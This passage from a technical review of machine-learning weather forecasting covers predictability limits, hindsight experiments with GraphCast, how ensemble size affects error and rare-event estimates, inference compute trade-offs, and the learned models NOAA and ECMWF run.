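| Initial error compared with today's | b = 0 | b = 0.0005 per day |
|---|---|---|
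| Same | 9.7 days | 9.6 days |
| Half | 11.7 days | 11.3 days |
| A tenth | 16.3 days | 13.3 days |
| A hundredth | 22.9 days | 13.5 days |

The first halving of the initial error would extend forecasts by nearly the full two days either way. The butterfly effect becomes the main limit only when the initial error falls to around a tenth of today's.

The experiment covers only six start dates and relies on ECMWF's model to reproduce real error growth. Zhang and colleagues could run only one pair of forecasts with a 3 km American model, and errors grew there at about the same rate. They think a still finer model would probably show faster growth at small scales, which would make two weeks slightly optimistic. Selz and Craig have since found a similar limit with the German model ICON. They ran it with initial uncertainty ranging from 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent of today's level, and the gains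 from reducing uncertainty faded below about 10 per cent. The limit was 12 to 13 days, though the exact figure depends on how much error is acceptable.

These limits apply to a single forecast of the weather at a particular moment. An ensemble can beat long-term averages further ahead. *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, a conference talk on ECMWF's ensemble, puts the limit of that advantage at 16 to 23 days for values at single grid points.

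### Thirty days of skill with hindsight

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges the two-week limit by testing whether any initial state would let GraphCast, a learned model, follow the real weather for longer. Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from an ERA5 state and compared the forecast with what ERA5 recorded over the following days. Software calculated how a slight change to each of the network's inputs would change the forecast's error, and they nudged the initial state to reduce that error. They repeated this hundreds of times while lengthening the forecast.

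They did this for 732 start times in 2020, using a version of GraphCast with 1° spacing. The adjusted states lowered the squared error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, equivalent to a fall of about 63 per cent in RMSE. Every start time improved by at least 77 per cent. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, adjusted over 32 days, the anomaly correlation for 500 hPa height stayed above the usual 60 per cent threshold until day 27.5. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in an analysis.

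Forecasters cannot use this method because it needs the weather of the following weeks as an input. But Vonich and Hakim argue that if an initial state exists that makes a model follow the real atmosphere for four weeks, then the large-scale atmosphere must be predictable for at least that long, and errors in small features may affect large ones less than Lorenz thought.

The procedure may be fitting the initial state to GraphCast's faults. Vonich and Hakim point out that the adjustable inputs amount to only 1.6 per cent of the numbers the forecast has to match, and that the method worked equally well on a different reanalysis. But when they gave the adjusted states to Huawei's Pangu-Weather, the benefit was much smaller. At day four the squared error fell by 62 per cent in GraphCast and 21 per cent in Pangu-Weather. Some of this difference arises because Pangu-Weather can't use all of the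 adjusted inputs.

Vonich and Hakim's follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakens the claim further. They left the ERA5 state alone and instead adjusted the network separately for each of 36 start dates. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers, 0.25 per cent of GraphCast's size, also lowered the ten-day error by 86 per cent. Adjusting either the initial state or the model can apparently remove most of the error, so a good fit to known weather doesn't show which of them caused it.

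To separate errors in the initial state from errors in GraphCast, the researchers also tested changes to the initial state in Pangu-Weather. The procedure could change the initial state only if doing so improved both models' forecasts. Otherwise, it had to change GraphCast's network. The table gives the average fall in RMSE for 500 hPa height over ten days, using the adjusted initial state alone.

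| | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Without the referee | 79% | 14% |
| With the referee | 31% | 21% |

More than half of GraphCast's gain was specific to GraphCast. The rest is better evidence of real errors in ERA5's states, although some of it could still come from faults that GraphCast shares with the model used to check it. Vonich and Hakim now write that the new results make their earlier 30-day interpretation less certain, because the two can't tell where meaningful tracking of the weather ends and overfitting begins.

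### Learned models without a butterfly effect

Another reason for doubt comes from a test in which Selz and Craig gave six learned models tiny differences in their initial states, 0.1 per cent of the present uncertainty, and compared them with ICON. In ICON, run on a 2.5 km grid, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no such rapid growth. GraphCast and GenCast, a learned ensemble model from Google DeepMind, showed faster early growth, but it was noise spread evenly over the map and unconnected to rain. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth vanished when Selz and Craig ran the models on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor, which suggests that rounding errors had caused it.

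Size made no difference, even though Aurora has about 35 times as many parameters as GraphCast and was trained on far more varied data. Selz and Craig blame the analyses used for training. The errors in those analyses are about a thousand times larger than the differences in the test, so a network of any size trained on them has no examples from which to learn how a tiny difference grows.

This does undermine the 30-day result as evidence about the atmosphere. In a model where small errors grow slowly, a well-chosen initial state can steer the forecast for weeks, whether or not that is possible in the real atmosphere. In their earlier paper, Vonich and Hakim got little from adjusting beyond 14 days at ordinary numerical precision, but reached 32 days by doubling the precision. This is also what we would expect if most of GraphCast's fast-growing error came from rounding rather than a physical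 process.

Vonich and Hakim can fairly reply that their forecasts tracked the recorded weather, not another run of GraphCast. If unseen showers had pushed the atmosphere onto a new course in the second week, a state fixed on day zero should not have been able to follow it. The most likely explanation is that the procedure used the later weather to tune about 11 million input numbers, so it could have built in corrections for disturbances that had not yet begun. Vonich and Hakim suggest trying physics-based models, and running the adjusted states in one with a fine grid would be a better test. Until someone does that, the two-week estimate for day-to-day weather has better support, even though it too rests on simulations.

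Failing to reproduce the butterfly effect may even help learned models. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained networks on a toy atmosphere invented by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than networks trained on the full data. Only the networks trained on the full data reproduced the full system's explosive error growth. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that learned weather models capture the average effect of small features on large ones without reproducing the fast-growing errors of the small features.

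They found the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, which comes as separate networks with different time steps. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The one-hour network showed something like a butterfly effect but gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean than the one in the toy system, because the one-hour network takes 24 times as many steps and adds a new error at each. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards, and one of them was skilful 6.5 days into the past. Physics-based equations break down almost at once when run backwards, so a learned model can evidently be accurate while behaving quite unlike the atmosphere.

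Selz and Craig see no sign that this harms everyday forecasts, because the real uncertainty in the initial state is much larger than a butterfly-sized disturbance. They warn that it could matter in rare situations, such as when heavy thunderstorms over North America disturb the weather downstream. Learned ensembles are also more realistic. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on one start date. For features of about 400 km, three had roughly the right spread from their first output. The ensemble version of NeuralGCM began with less than a tenth of that spread and never caught up.

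### What happens to the scaling law at longer lead times

If initial errors and chaos make up a growing share of the error as a forecast goes on, extra training compute should help less at longer lead times. Kiefer and colleagues tested this on the networks from *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, which included many sizes at each compute budget. They ran 240-hour forecasts starting every 12 hours in 2018–2022 and fitted a separate power law of RMSE against compute for each lead time.

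The exponent was largest in the first hours and then moved towards zero. A straight line fit the points almost perfectly at six hours, worst at around 190 to 200 hours, and somewhat better again by 240. Kiefer and colleagues don't draw strong conclusions from the worst fit. It may reflect a change in which variables dominate the total.

Error in most variables grew fastest on the first day, whereas error growth in geopotential sped up until the middle of the forecast and then slowed. At long lead times, the compute law fitted poorly for north–south wind near the ground, humidity high in the atmosphere and geopotential at several levels, so a forecaster who cares about one of these can't rely on a law fitted to the average.

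The exponent would fall at longer lead times with or without a predictability limit. Setting b = 0 in the growth equation removes any ceiling on the forecast range. If ten times the compute then reduces the early RMSE by 22 per cent, as the six-hour law implies, and a and ε₀ are as before, the better model's advantage is 18 per cent on day five and less than 3 per cent on day ten. The exponent falls from 0.11 to 0.01 only because both forecasts are nearing the maximum possible error. The better forecast stays about 17 hours ahead throughout.

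The training could also explain some of the flattening. These networks were trained only to predict the next six hours, so they weren't trained to handle their own accumulated errors. The 204-million-parameter network in the earlier study needed training on eight-step forecasts to match GraphCast at longer lead times. Repeating the experiment with multi-step training at every level of compute would show how much of the flattening comes from the training method. For now, the steep six-hour exponent is a poor guide to how much extra compute would improve a forecast for next week.

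### Two to six weeks ahead

Forecasts beyond two weeks estimate whether a week will be warmer or wetter than usual, not whether it will rain on a particular afternoon. They depend on slow patterns that outlast individual storms. One is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a region of heavy rain that travels east through the tropics over several weeks. Another is sudden stratospheric warming, in which the winds high above the Arctic collapse, altering the weather below for weeks.

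Physics-based models had already become much better at predicting the Madden–Julian Oscillation. ECMWF reports that its 2013 ensemble could predict it about 27 days ahead, which suggests that the two-week limit does not apply to everything in the atmosphere. The lead time had grown by roughly a day every year since 2004, about ten times as fast as for ordinary forecasts.

In December 2026 the centre announced a learned model for this range. According to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), the model matches the skill of the physics-based ensemble from week two to week six, with much smaller systematic errors. It also predicts the rain-related part of the Madden–Julian Oscillation about eight days further ahead. ECMWF kept 2007 to 2011 out of training for the tests because events like stratospheric warmings happen only a few times a year, too few to test on a single year. The model is running experimentally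 in real time.

Little in the design suggests that these gains came from more computing. AIFS-SUBS has a grid spacing of about 1°, four times as coarse as that of AIFS-ENS, ECMWF's learned ensemble for shorter lead times. It also moves forward a day at a time instead of six hours, so a six-week forecast takes 42 steps rather than 168, and errors have fewer chances to build up. ECMWF also added levels in the stratosphere and a measure of the heat radiated to space, which shows where tropical storm clouds are. These additions take some extra computing, but ECMWF made them to give the network information about the slow patterns that make such forecasts possible.

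Computing can still help at this range by producing training data, such as the 11,000 simulated years that helped with four-week forecasts in the previous section. How much a larger network would add is unknown. Finding out would require training one design with several different amounts of computing and scoring the forecasts at week four, as Subramanian and colleagues did at six hours.

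## What more computing at forecast time buys

For a learned model, the inference compute for one forecast comes to

C = M·S·n·c

where M is the number of ensemble members, S the number of time steps, n the number of times the network runs per step, and c the arithmetic in one run, which depends on the network and the grid. A centre can make more members, refine each step more often or use a finer grid. It can also make several forecasts by different routes and average them. These choices reduce different parts of the error, so inference compute has no single scaling exponent.

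### More members and the average forecast

Suppose an ensemble is reliable, meaning that the real weather behaves like one more member. For a given place and time, the members and the weather are then independent draws from one distribution, with mean μ and variance σ². The weather misses μ with an expected squared error of σ². The average of M members also misses μ, with an expected squared error of σ²/M. The two misses are independent, so their squares add:

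expected squared error = σ² + σ²/M = σ²(1 + 1/M)

Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, use the same factor to check whether an ensemble's spread matches its error.

| Members | Expected squared error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2σ² | 1.414σ |
| 10 | 1.1σ² | 1.049σ |
| 50 | 1.02σ² | 1.010σ |
| 1,000 | 1.001σ² | 1.0005σ |

Going from one ensemble member to ten lowers the RMSE by 26 per cent, and going from 10 to 50 lowers it by another 4 per cent. Going from 50 to 1,000 takes 20 times the computing and lowers it by about 1 per cent, a scaling exponent of roughly 0.003. Only a better model or initial state can reduce the remaining error, σ².

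A network trained on squared error gains less from the first few members, because its single forecast is already close to μ. This is probably why turning Aardvark into a 49-member ensemble lowered its RMSE by 11 per cent rather than nearly 30.

CRPS follows the same rule. It is the average distance between the members and the weather, minus half the average distance between members. Let D be the expected distance between two independent draws. For M members, the first term is D and the second is ½D(1 − 1/M), since one in M of the pairs matches a member with itself. CRPS is therefore ½D(1 + 1/M), so going from 50 to 1,000 members improves it by about 2 per cent.

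### Rare events

Larger ensembles are much more useful for estimating small probabilities. If an event has probability p, the share of members that predict it varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/M). Relative to p, this sampling error is

√((1 − p)/(pM))

The table applies the formula to an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

| Members | Relative sampling error | Chance that no member predicts the event |
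|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 7,424 | 0.37 | 0.06% |

If an event has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening, a 50-member ensemble will nearly always estimate its probability as zero. Otherwise the estimate will be at least 2 per cent, which is 20 times too high. Quadrupling the number of members halves the sampling error, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5. This is far steeper than any slope for RMSE, but it applies only to the error that comes from having too few members.

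Small probabilities matter when preparing for an event costs far less than the damage it would do. In the cost-loss model that Price and colleagues use, preparing makes sense whenever the probability of the event exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss. Suppose that ratio is 1 per cent for a heatwave whose real probability is 1.5 per cent. There is a 47 per cent chance that no member of a 50-member ensemble predicts the heatwave, and a city relying on the raw ensemble would then do nothing. With 7,424 members, the estimated probability would almost never fall below the threshold.

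### An ensemble of 7,424 members

In *Huge Ensembles Part I*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) built an ensemble of this size from SFNO, one of the designs in the scaling experiments. They trained 29 networks, each with 1.1 billion parameters, from different random starting values. To vary the initial state, they added a little noise, ran the network forward, shrank the resulting differences and repeated the process. This method, called breeding, finds the disturbances that grow fastest. They made 128 disturbances for each network and both added and subtracted each one, which gave 256 starting states per network and 7,424 members in all.

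In the companion paper, *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024), Mahesh, Collins and colleagues used this ensemble to run 15-day forecasts starting on each day of June, July and August 2023, the hottest summer on record at the time. They chose its size because, if the members follow a normal distribution, the most extreme of about 7,000 will lie about four standard deviations from the mean. Reaching five standard deviations would take about a million members.

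The 92 forecasts used 18,432 GPU-hours, or about 200 each. Training the 29 networks had taken about 119,000 GPU-hours, with each network running for 16 hours on 256 A100s. Within 20 months, a centre that ran the ensemble daily would have used as many GPU-hours on forecasts as on training. Storage was also a problem, since twelve variables filled 2 petabytes and saving all of them would have taken about 25. Mahesh and colleagues suggest sharing the trained networks and starting states instead, so that other researchers can regenerate the members they need.

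Comparing the full ensemble with a 58-member version made from the same networks provides a controlled test of ensemble size. The full ensemble improved CRPS by less than about 5 per cent. The formula for a reliable ensemble gives an improvement of 1.7 per cent, so there was little to gain from the extra members.

The benefit was clearer for extreme heat. In a ten-day forecast for Shreveport, Louisiana, 10 of the 58 members predicted extreme heat, a probability of 17 per cent with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.6 to 28. In the full ensemble, 1,340 members did, a probability of 18 per cent with an interval from 17.1 to 18.9. The larger ensemble hardly changed the estimate but made it much more precise. These intervals cover only sampling error, so they would be just as narrow if every member were too warm.

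Mahesh and colleagues also scored the members above a high temperature threshold separately, counting only the cases in which extreme heat occurred. The large ensemble scored about 20 per cent better than the small one. They point out that a forecaster who always predicted heat would do well on this test. But they argue that the large ensemble did not gain by overpredicting heat, because its ordinary CRPS and reliability were no worse than those of the small one.

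The large ensemble also contained more of the extremes that happened. On 23 August 2023, heat and humidity made it feel like 43 °C in Kansas City. Ten days ahead, no member of ECMWF's ensemble had both the temperature and the humidity high enough, but some of the large ensemble's 7,424 members did. At each location, the error of the best member fell by up to half as the ensemble grew. Nobody can tell in advance which member will be best, so this improvement is more useful for studying how a heatwave developed than for forecasting one.

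Statistical methods can reduce the number of members needed. Mahesh and colleagues needed about 7,000 members to estimate the 1-in-1,000 extremes of average land temperature without bias by direct counting. When they fitted a curve from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the tails of distributions, 3,000 were enough.

### Errors that all members share

If every member is wrong by the same amount β, averaging leaves that error in place:

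expected squared error = β² + σ²(1 + 1/M)

If the bias is half the spread (β = 0.5σ), going from 50 to 1,000 members lowers the RMSE by 0.7 per cent, while keeping 50 members and halving the bias lowers it by 8 per cent.

Bias distorts estimates of rare events more than estimates of common ones. If temperatures follow a normal distribution, a temperature with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. If all ensemble members are too cool by 0.3 standard deviations, the estimated chance settles at about 1 in 2,900 as the ensemble grows, because adding members reduces sampling error but not bias.

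The huge ensemble shows signs of such a problem. If an ensemble of 7,424 members is reliable, the real temperature should exceed all of them in 1 case out of 7,425, or 0.013 per cent. Mahesh and colleagues looked at places and times that were warmer than average, which could roughly double the expected rate. In 0.32 per cent of these cases, more than ten times that rate, the real temperature exceeded every member even though ECMWF's much smaller ensemble had one that was warm enough. They suggest that the huge ensemble's mean may have been biased in these cases, though too little spread would have a similar effect. ECMWF's ensemble missed the heat more often, in about 3.5 per cent of cases, and the larger one caught most of those.

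Combining separately trained networks can reduce errors that arise by chance in training, since these differ from one network to the next. *U-Cast* (Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu, 2026) compares an ensemble from one network with an ensemble from four that shared their main training and differed only in a short final stage. Using four lowered the CRPS for 500 hPa geopotential by about 3 per cent at one and three days ahead and by 1 per cent at ten. The four networks required extra training, but each ensemble member took no more computing to produce. Errors inherited from ERA5 or from the initial analysis remain, because all the networks share them.

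### How learned models produce different members

Mahesh and colleagues made their ensemble from networks trained to give a single forecast. Newer models learn to produce varied ensemble members directly, and the computing needed at forecast time depends heavily on the method they use.

GenCast uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. For each 12-hour step, the network starts with a map of random noise and uses the two latest states of the atmosphere to turn it into a plausible change in the weather through repeated small refinements. Different noise produces a different member of the ensemble. Price and colleagues use 20 refinements per step, and all but the last require two runs of the network, for a total of 39. A 15-day forecast has 30 steps, so each member takes 1,170 runs, or about eight minutes on one Google TPU v5 processor.

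Other developers train the network on CRPS, so that one run is enough for each step. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, present a model of this type called FGN. In training, the network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, from the same starting point, and the error measure compares them with the actual weather y:

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

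If the temperature is 15 degrees and the forecasts are 14 and 16, the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If both forecasts are 14, the score is 1. If they are 16 and 18, the score is 2 − 1 = 1. The network therefore does best when the difference between its forecasts roughly matches its uncertainty.

Scoring each location separately does not penalise a set of forecasts that gets the range of temperatures right in each of two neighbouring towns but combines them in impossible ways. FGN draws all its variation at each step from a list of 32 random numbers, which affects the whole globe at once. Alet and colleagues think this pushes the network towards coherent weather maps, since 32 numbers cannot vary 87 million output values independently. Some of FGN's maps still contain faint honeycomb patterns, possibly because the constraint is slightly too tight.

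In *FourCastNet 3*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) address the same weakness by applying the error measure, CRPS, to the strength of weather patterns of each size as well as to the values at each location. They report accuracy almost equal to GenCast's and forecasts that keep realistic detail for up to 60 days.

The table lists each model's computing time on a quarter-degree grid. It includes ASTRA, which Choi and Hong (2026) also trained on CRPS in *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution with two-sided transport attention*. The times are only roughly comparable because the processors differ.

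| Model | Source | Network runs per 15-day member | Time per member | Training, in processor-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | Price and colleagues | 1,170 | 8 minutes (TPU v5) | 160 |
| SFNO ensemble | Mahesh and colleagues | 60 | 1 minute (A100) | 171 for each of 29 networks |
| FGN | Alet and colleagues | 60 | just under 1 minute (TPU v5p) | 490 for each of 4 networks |
| FourCastNet 3 | Bonev and colleagues | 60 | 1 minute (H100) | about 3,300 for the main stage |
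| ASTRA | Choi and Hong | 60 | 46 seconds (RTX 5090) | 19 |

FGN has about three times as many parameters as GenCast and makes twice as many time steps, yet it is eight times faster. Its CRPS is also 6.5 per cent lower on average. Some of that improvement comes from more training, since its four networks took about 12 times as many processor-days to train as GenCast. But Alet and colleagues tested a version with a single network of GenCast's width and depth, and it beat GenCast on almost every measure. So diffusion's many extra runs of the network are evidently not necessary for that level of accuracy.

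ASTRA, which took less training, supports the same conclusion. Choi and Hong report that it matches GenCast's average CRPS for five upper-air variables over the first ten days. Each ensemble member takes 1.9 × 10¹⁵ operations, while the version of GenCast that runs on graphics processors takes 39 times as many (7.5 × 10¹⁶). ASTRA can run 50 members in less than 40 minutes on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. At that speed, 7,424 members would take about four days.

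None of this shows how more refinement would affect GenCast itself. Price and colleagues report its scores at 20 refinements per step. Measuring how the scores change with refinement would require running the same trained network at other settings, such as 10 and 40.

### Averaging forecasts made with different time steps

*Scaling transformer neural networks for skillful and reliable medium-range weather forecasting* (2023) describes another use of computing at forecast time. Its model, Stormer, takes the length of the time step as an input, and its developers trained it on steps of 6, 12 and 24 hours in random order. Stormer can therefore forecast tomorrow's weather in one 24-hour step, two 12-hour steps, four 6-hour steps or a mixture, and the forecaster can average the results.

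How much this helps depends on how similar the errors are. If K forecasts each have a mean squared error of e², and the correlation between their errors is r, the average has an error of

e²[r + (1 − r)/K]

All of Stormer's routes use the same network and initial state, so the correlation between their errors, r, is probably high. With r = 0.9, averaging three routes lowers the RMSE by 3.4 per cent, and even an unlimited number would lower it by only 5.1 per cent. For a ten-day forecast, the three routes with equal steps need 40, 20 and 10 runs, a total of 70, 75 per cent more than the 6-hour route alone.

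The members of a reliable ensemble have r = 0.5, since their errors have only the actual weather in common. Putting that into the formula gives σ²(1 + 1/M) again. Averaging Stormer's routes also smooths out details on which they disagree, so part of any improvement in RMSE comes from blurring, which also complicated Aardvark's scores.

### Finer grids and the search for a slope

Halving the grid spacing multiplies a physics-based model's work by about eight, but a learned model can keep the same time step, so its work grows by a factor nearer four, and it can be less. Rühling Cachay and colleagues list ECMWF's learned ensemble at about one minute per member on a grid of roughly 1° and four minutes at 0.25° on the same type of processor, a fourfold increase for about two halvings of the spacing.

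Comparing U-Cast with GenCast gives some idea of how much a finer grid helps. U-Cast uses a 1.5° grid, with one thirty-sixth as many points as GenCast's, and completes 60 steps in about two seconds on an H100. In its developers' tests, which scored both models at 1.5°, the version with four networks had a CRPS 0.2 per cent lower than GenCast's on average. It did worse mainly for temperature near the ground and for forecasts 12 hours ahead, where GenCast's finer grid should help most.

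That comparison leaves out much of what a finer grid is for, because scores at 1.5° don't measure smaller details. A 1.5° grid can't represent any wave shorter than about 330 km at the equator. After five days, ASTRA's members still had realistic temperature variations near the ground at wavelengths down to 63 km, enough to show the cold arc of the Alps. But 63 km is also the shortest wavelength that ERA5 resolves, according to Choi and Hong, so an even finer grid would add little unless developers found more detailed training data. Mahesh and colleagues leave open whether a centre should use spare computing for more members or for a finer grid.

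U-Cast is also one of the few 2026 projects to plot forecast skill against inference time, but the plot compares different models, so it does not show how one model's skill changes with more inference time. No 2026 study seems to vary only the number of refinements or the grid in a single trained model. The clearest controlled test of ensemble size is still the 2024 comparison of 58 members with 7,424.

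Energy use is even less certain. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) reports that no weather system in daily use has published measurements of its forecasts' energy use. The paper estimates this energy from running times and the processors' rated power, then divides each model's skill by the result. Pangu-Weather scores 2.7 times as high as GraphCast when only the energy used for forecasts is counted, but GraphCast scores more than 20 times as high when training is included. Training took about 62,000 kilowatt-hours for Pangu-Weather and 2,900 for GraphCast. Such ratios favour small models and do not show whether a centre would get better forecasts by using more energy.

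Centres may also be able to run more ensemble members on the same hardware. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) reports that models need a fraction of the computing, with a negligible loss of skill, when they calculate with 16-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones.

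## Comparisons among published models and systems in daily use

If training compute were the main reason some learned models forecast better than others, the published models trained with the most compute would have the best scores. Rühling Cachay and colleagues list training times for about ten ensemble models and, for several of them, a common score, the CRPS of forecasts for 2020 on a 1.5° grid.

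### Training compute and scores side by side

The table gives their scores for 500 hPa geopotential, where ten units equal about one metre of height. It also gives a rough upper limit on training compute, calculated as processor-days multiplied by the processor's advertised top speed. The GenCast figure assumes the faster of Google's two version-5 processors. The true totals are lower, possibly much lower, since the designs that Yu and colleagues timed reached between 0.02 and 37 per cent of top speed.

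| Model | Grid | Training, processor-days | Ceiling on training compute, operations | CRPS, 1 day | CRPS, 3 days | CRPS, 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchesWeatherGen | 1.5° | 45 (V100) | 5 × 10²⁰ | 21.2 | 55.8 | 254 |
| U-Cast, one network | 1.5° | 8.2 (H200) | 7 × 10²⁰ | 20.3 | 55.2 | 256 |
| U-Cast, four networks | 1.5° | 11.8 (H200) | 1 × 10²¹ | 19.6 | 53.5 | 253 |
| GenCast | 0.25° | 160 (TPU v5) | 6 × 10²¹ | 20.2 | 54.3 | 254 |
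| NeuralGCM | about 1.5° | 1,280 (TPU v5e) | 2 × 10²² | 22.9 | 54.6 | 254 |
| ECMWF ensemble | 18 km | none | none | 22.4 | 58.3 | 262 |

The ceilings differ by a factor of about 45, but by day ten the scores of all the learned models are within about 1 per cent of each other. NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with a physics-based core, has the highest ceiling and the worst one-day score.

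Different pairs of models give slopes of opposite sign. At three days, GenCast has 13 times the ceiling of ArchesWeatherGen and a CRPS 2.7 per cent lower, which would be a scaling exponent of about 0.01. NeuralGCM has about 20 times the ceiling of the four-network U-Cast but a CRPS 2 per cent higher, so the exponent for that pair is negative. FGN and GenCast are probably the pair most favourable to compute, but even if FGN's longer training accounted for all of its 6.5 per cent advantage in CRPS, the exponent would be only 0.03.

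ArchesWeatherGen took relatively little computing to train because its developers split the task between two networks, as *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) describes. The first, trained on squared error, predicts the average outcome. The second learns only the residual, the difference between that prediction and the actual weather, and generates random examples of it by flow matching, a relative of diffusion. This takes less training than learning to generate the whole atmosphere. Forecasting is still slow, with a 60-step ensemble member taking 3.5 minutes on an A100, compared with 3.6 seconds for U-Cast.

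ArchesWeatherGen is also weaker than GenCast near the ground in the first days. Its one-day CRPS for the east–west wind is 11 per cent higher, although the two models are level by day ten. GenCast's finer grid or its extra training could explain the early gap.

### Why such a table cannot isolate compute

Developers seldom change only the compute. The next table shows how five well-known models differ in their published versions, according to Yu and colleagues.

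| Model | Parameters | Error measure in training | Variables, surface + upper air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 1.3 billion | Absolute error | about 4 + 5 |
| SFNO | 433 million | Squared error | about 8 + 5 |
| Pangu | 276 million | Absolute error | about 4 + 5 |
| AIFS | 255 million | Squared error | about 10 + 5 |
| GraphCast | 37 million | Squared error | about 5 + 6 |

Yu and colleagues ran a controlled comparison and searched for a workable learning rate for each design, and the ranking still depended on the length of training. GraphCast had the lowest error after 30 terabytes of training data, but Aurora had a lower error than GraphCast after 100. A table of published models shows each model's error only at the point where its developers stopped training.

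Tuning can matter more than everything in the first table combined. Rühling Cachay and colleagues replaced U-Cast's optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, with the one most weather models use. U-Cast's CRPS for 500 hPa geopotential rose by up to 15 per cent in forecasts one to three days ahead, though they think the usual optimiser could match the original's results with much longer training. In another test, skipping the first stage of training, in which the network learns to make a single forecast, raised the error in 12-hour temperature forecasts at 850 hPa by about 3 per cent for the same compute.

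They also ran one small test of extra compute by itself. Making four forecasts per training step instead of two doubled the compute needed for each step in the final stage but barely improved the CRPS.

### AERIS and the meaning of "scaling"

In *AERIS*, Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (2025) designed diffusion models with 1.3, 13, 40 and 80 billion parameters and ran them on Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory that shares its name with Microsoft's weather model. The 40-billion-parameter model used 10,080 nodes, each with six graphics processors, and sustained 10.21 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

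Most of the paper's scaling results concern the software's speed. Efficiency stayed at 95.5 per cent when the researchers increased the number of nodes and the amount of work together, and was 81.6 per cent when they added nodes to a fixed amount of work. These are impressive engineering results, but neither figure measures forecast error. All the forecasts came from the smallest model, so the paper does not test whether larger models are more accurate.

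That smallest model matched or beat ECMWF's ensemble and was competitive with GenCast in a test with 50 members and 155 start dates in 2020, although its members were too alike. It also ran for 90 days without becoming unstable.

The small model's training compute can be estimated from the larger model's speed. The 40-billion-parameter version processed 50 samples a second, using about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations per sample. The small model is 31.5 times smaller, so its 3 million training samples took roughly 2 × 10²² operations, about nine times as many as the larger of the two runs that did not match Subramanian and colleagues' scaling law. Those samples amount to about 51 passes through 40 years of six-hourly weather data.

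AERIS may tolerate so many passes over its training data because diffusion training adds different noise to a sample each time. But without shorter runs for comparison, nobody can tell whether the later passes helped.

Hatanpää and colleagues estimate that training the 13-billion-parameter version until it stops improving would take about a week on a machine comparable to Aurora, or 1.5 million node-hours. At the speed they measured, the 40-billion-parameter version would process 3 million samples in about 15 hours, or 150,000 node-hours. The first estimate is larger presumably because it assumes much longer training. Scoring several model sizes during training would finally show how much, if at all, the extra parameters improve forecasts.

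### What NOAA and ECMWF run

NOAA's learned global model, AIGFS, entered service in December 2025. NOAA's *Change Log* describes it as GraphCast fine-tuned on the agency's own analyses and ECMWF data. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that a 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes. The same forecast uses the 0.3 per cent of GFS's computing mentioned earlier. For the new systems as a group, CBS News reports computing savings of 91 to 99 per cent, excluding training.

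In early tests, NOAA's learned ensemble produced skilful forecasts 18 to 24 hours further ahead than its physics-based one. A hybrid that pools the members of both did better than either, as one would expect if their errors partly differ. This suggests that the physics-based members still provide information the learned ones lack.

*The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version of AIGFS predicted tropical cyclone tracks more accurately than GFS at five to six days, but intensity somewhat less accurately. Training on squared error blurs forecasts, which would produce this combination.

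NOAA addressed the problem in version 1.1 by changing the training. A National Weather Service notice lists an error measure based on weather patterns of different sizes, fine-tuning on four years of NOAA analyses, and training on forecasts up to 72 hours ahead. The new measure also uses wind speed and direction in place of the east–west and north–south components. If a town is equally likely to have a wind of 40 metres per second from the east or from the west, the average east–west component is zero, which looks like calm, but the average speed is still 40 metres per second. The agency reports better forecasts of cyclone intensity and rainfall, with less blurring, and does not mention a larger network.

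ECMWF says its learned model, AIFS, outperforms its physics-based model by up to 20 per cent on some measures. That is the gain on the best measure, so the typical gain is smaller. Rühling Cachay and colleagues report that a 15-day member of the physics-based ensemble takes an hour to run on 96 AMD processors, while a member of a learned ensemble takes four minutes on one A100. Training the learned ensemble at 0.25° took 896 processor-days on H100s, 3.5 times as many as training the 1° version.

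### Cyclones on a 28 km grid

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (August 2026) reported a learned model, WeatherNext Cyclones, that improved forecasts of both storm track and intensity. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Its three-day position error was around 100 km, well below that of ECMWF's ensemble. Its error in maximum wind was about 11 knots, lower than that of HWRF, a NOAA regional hurricane model.

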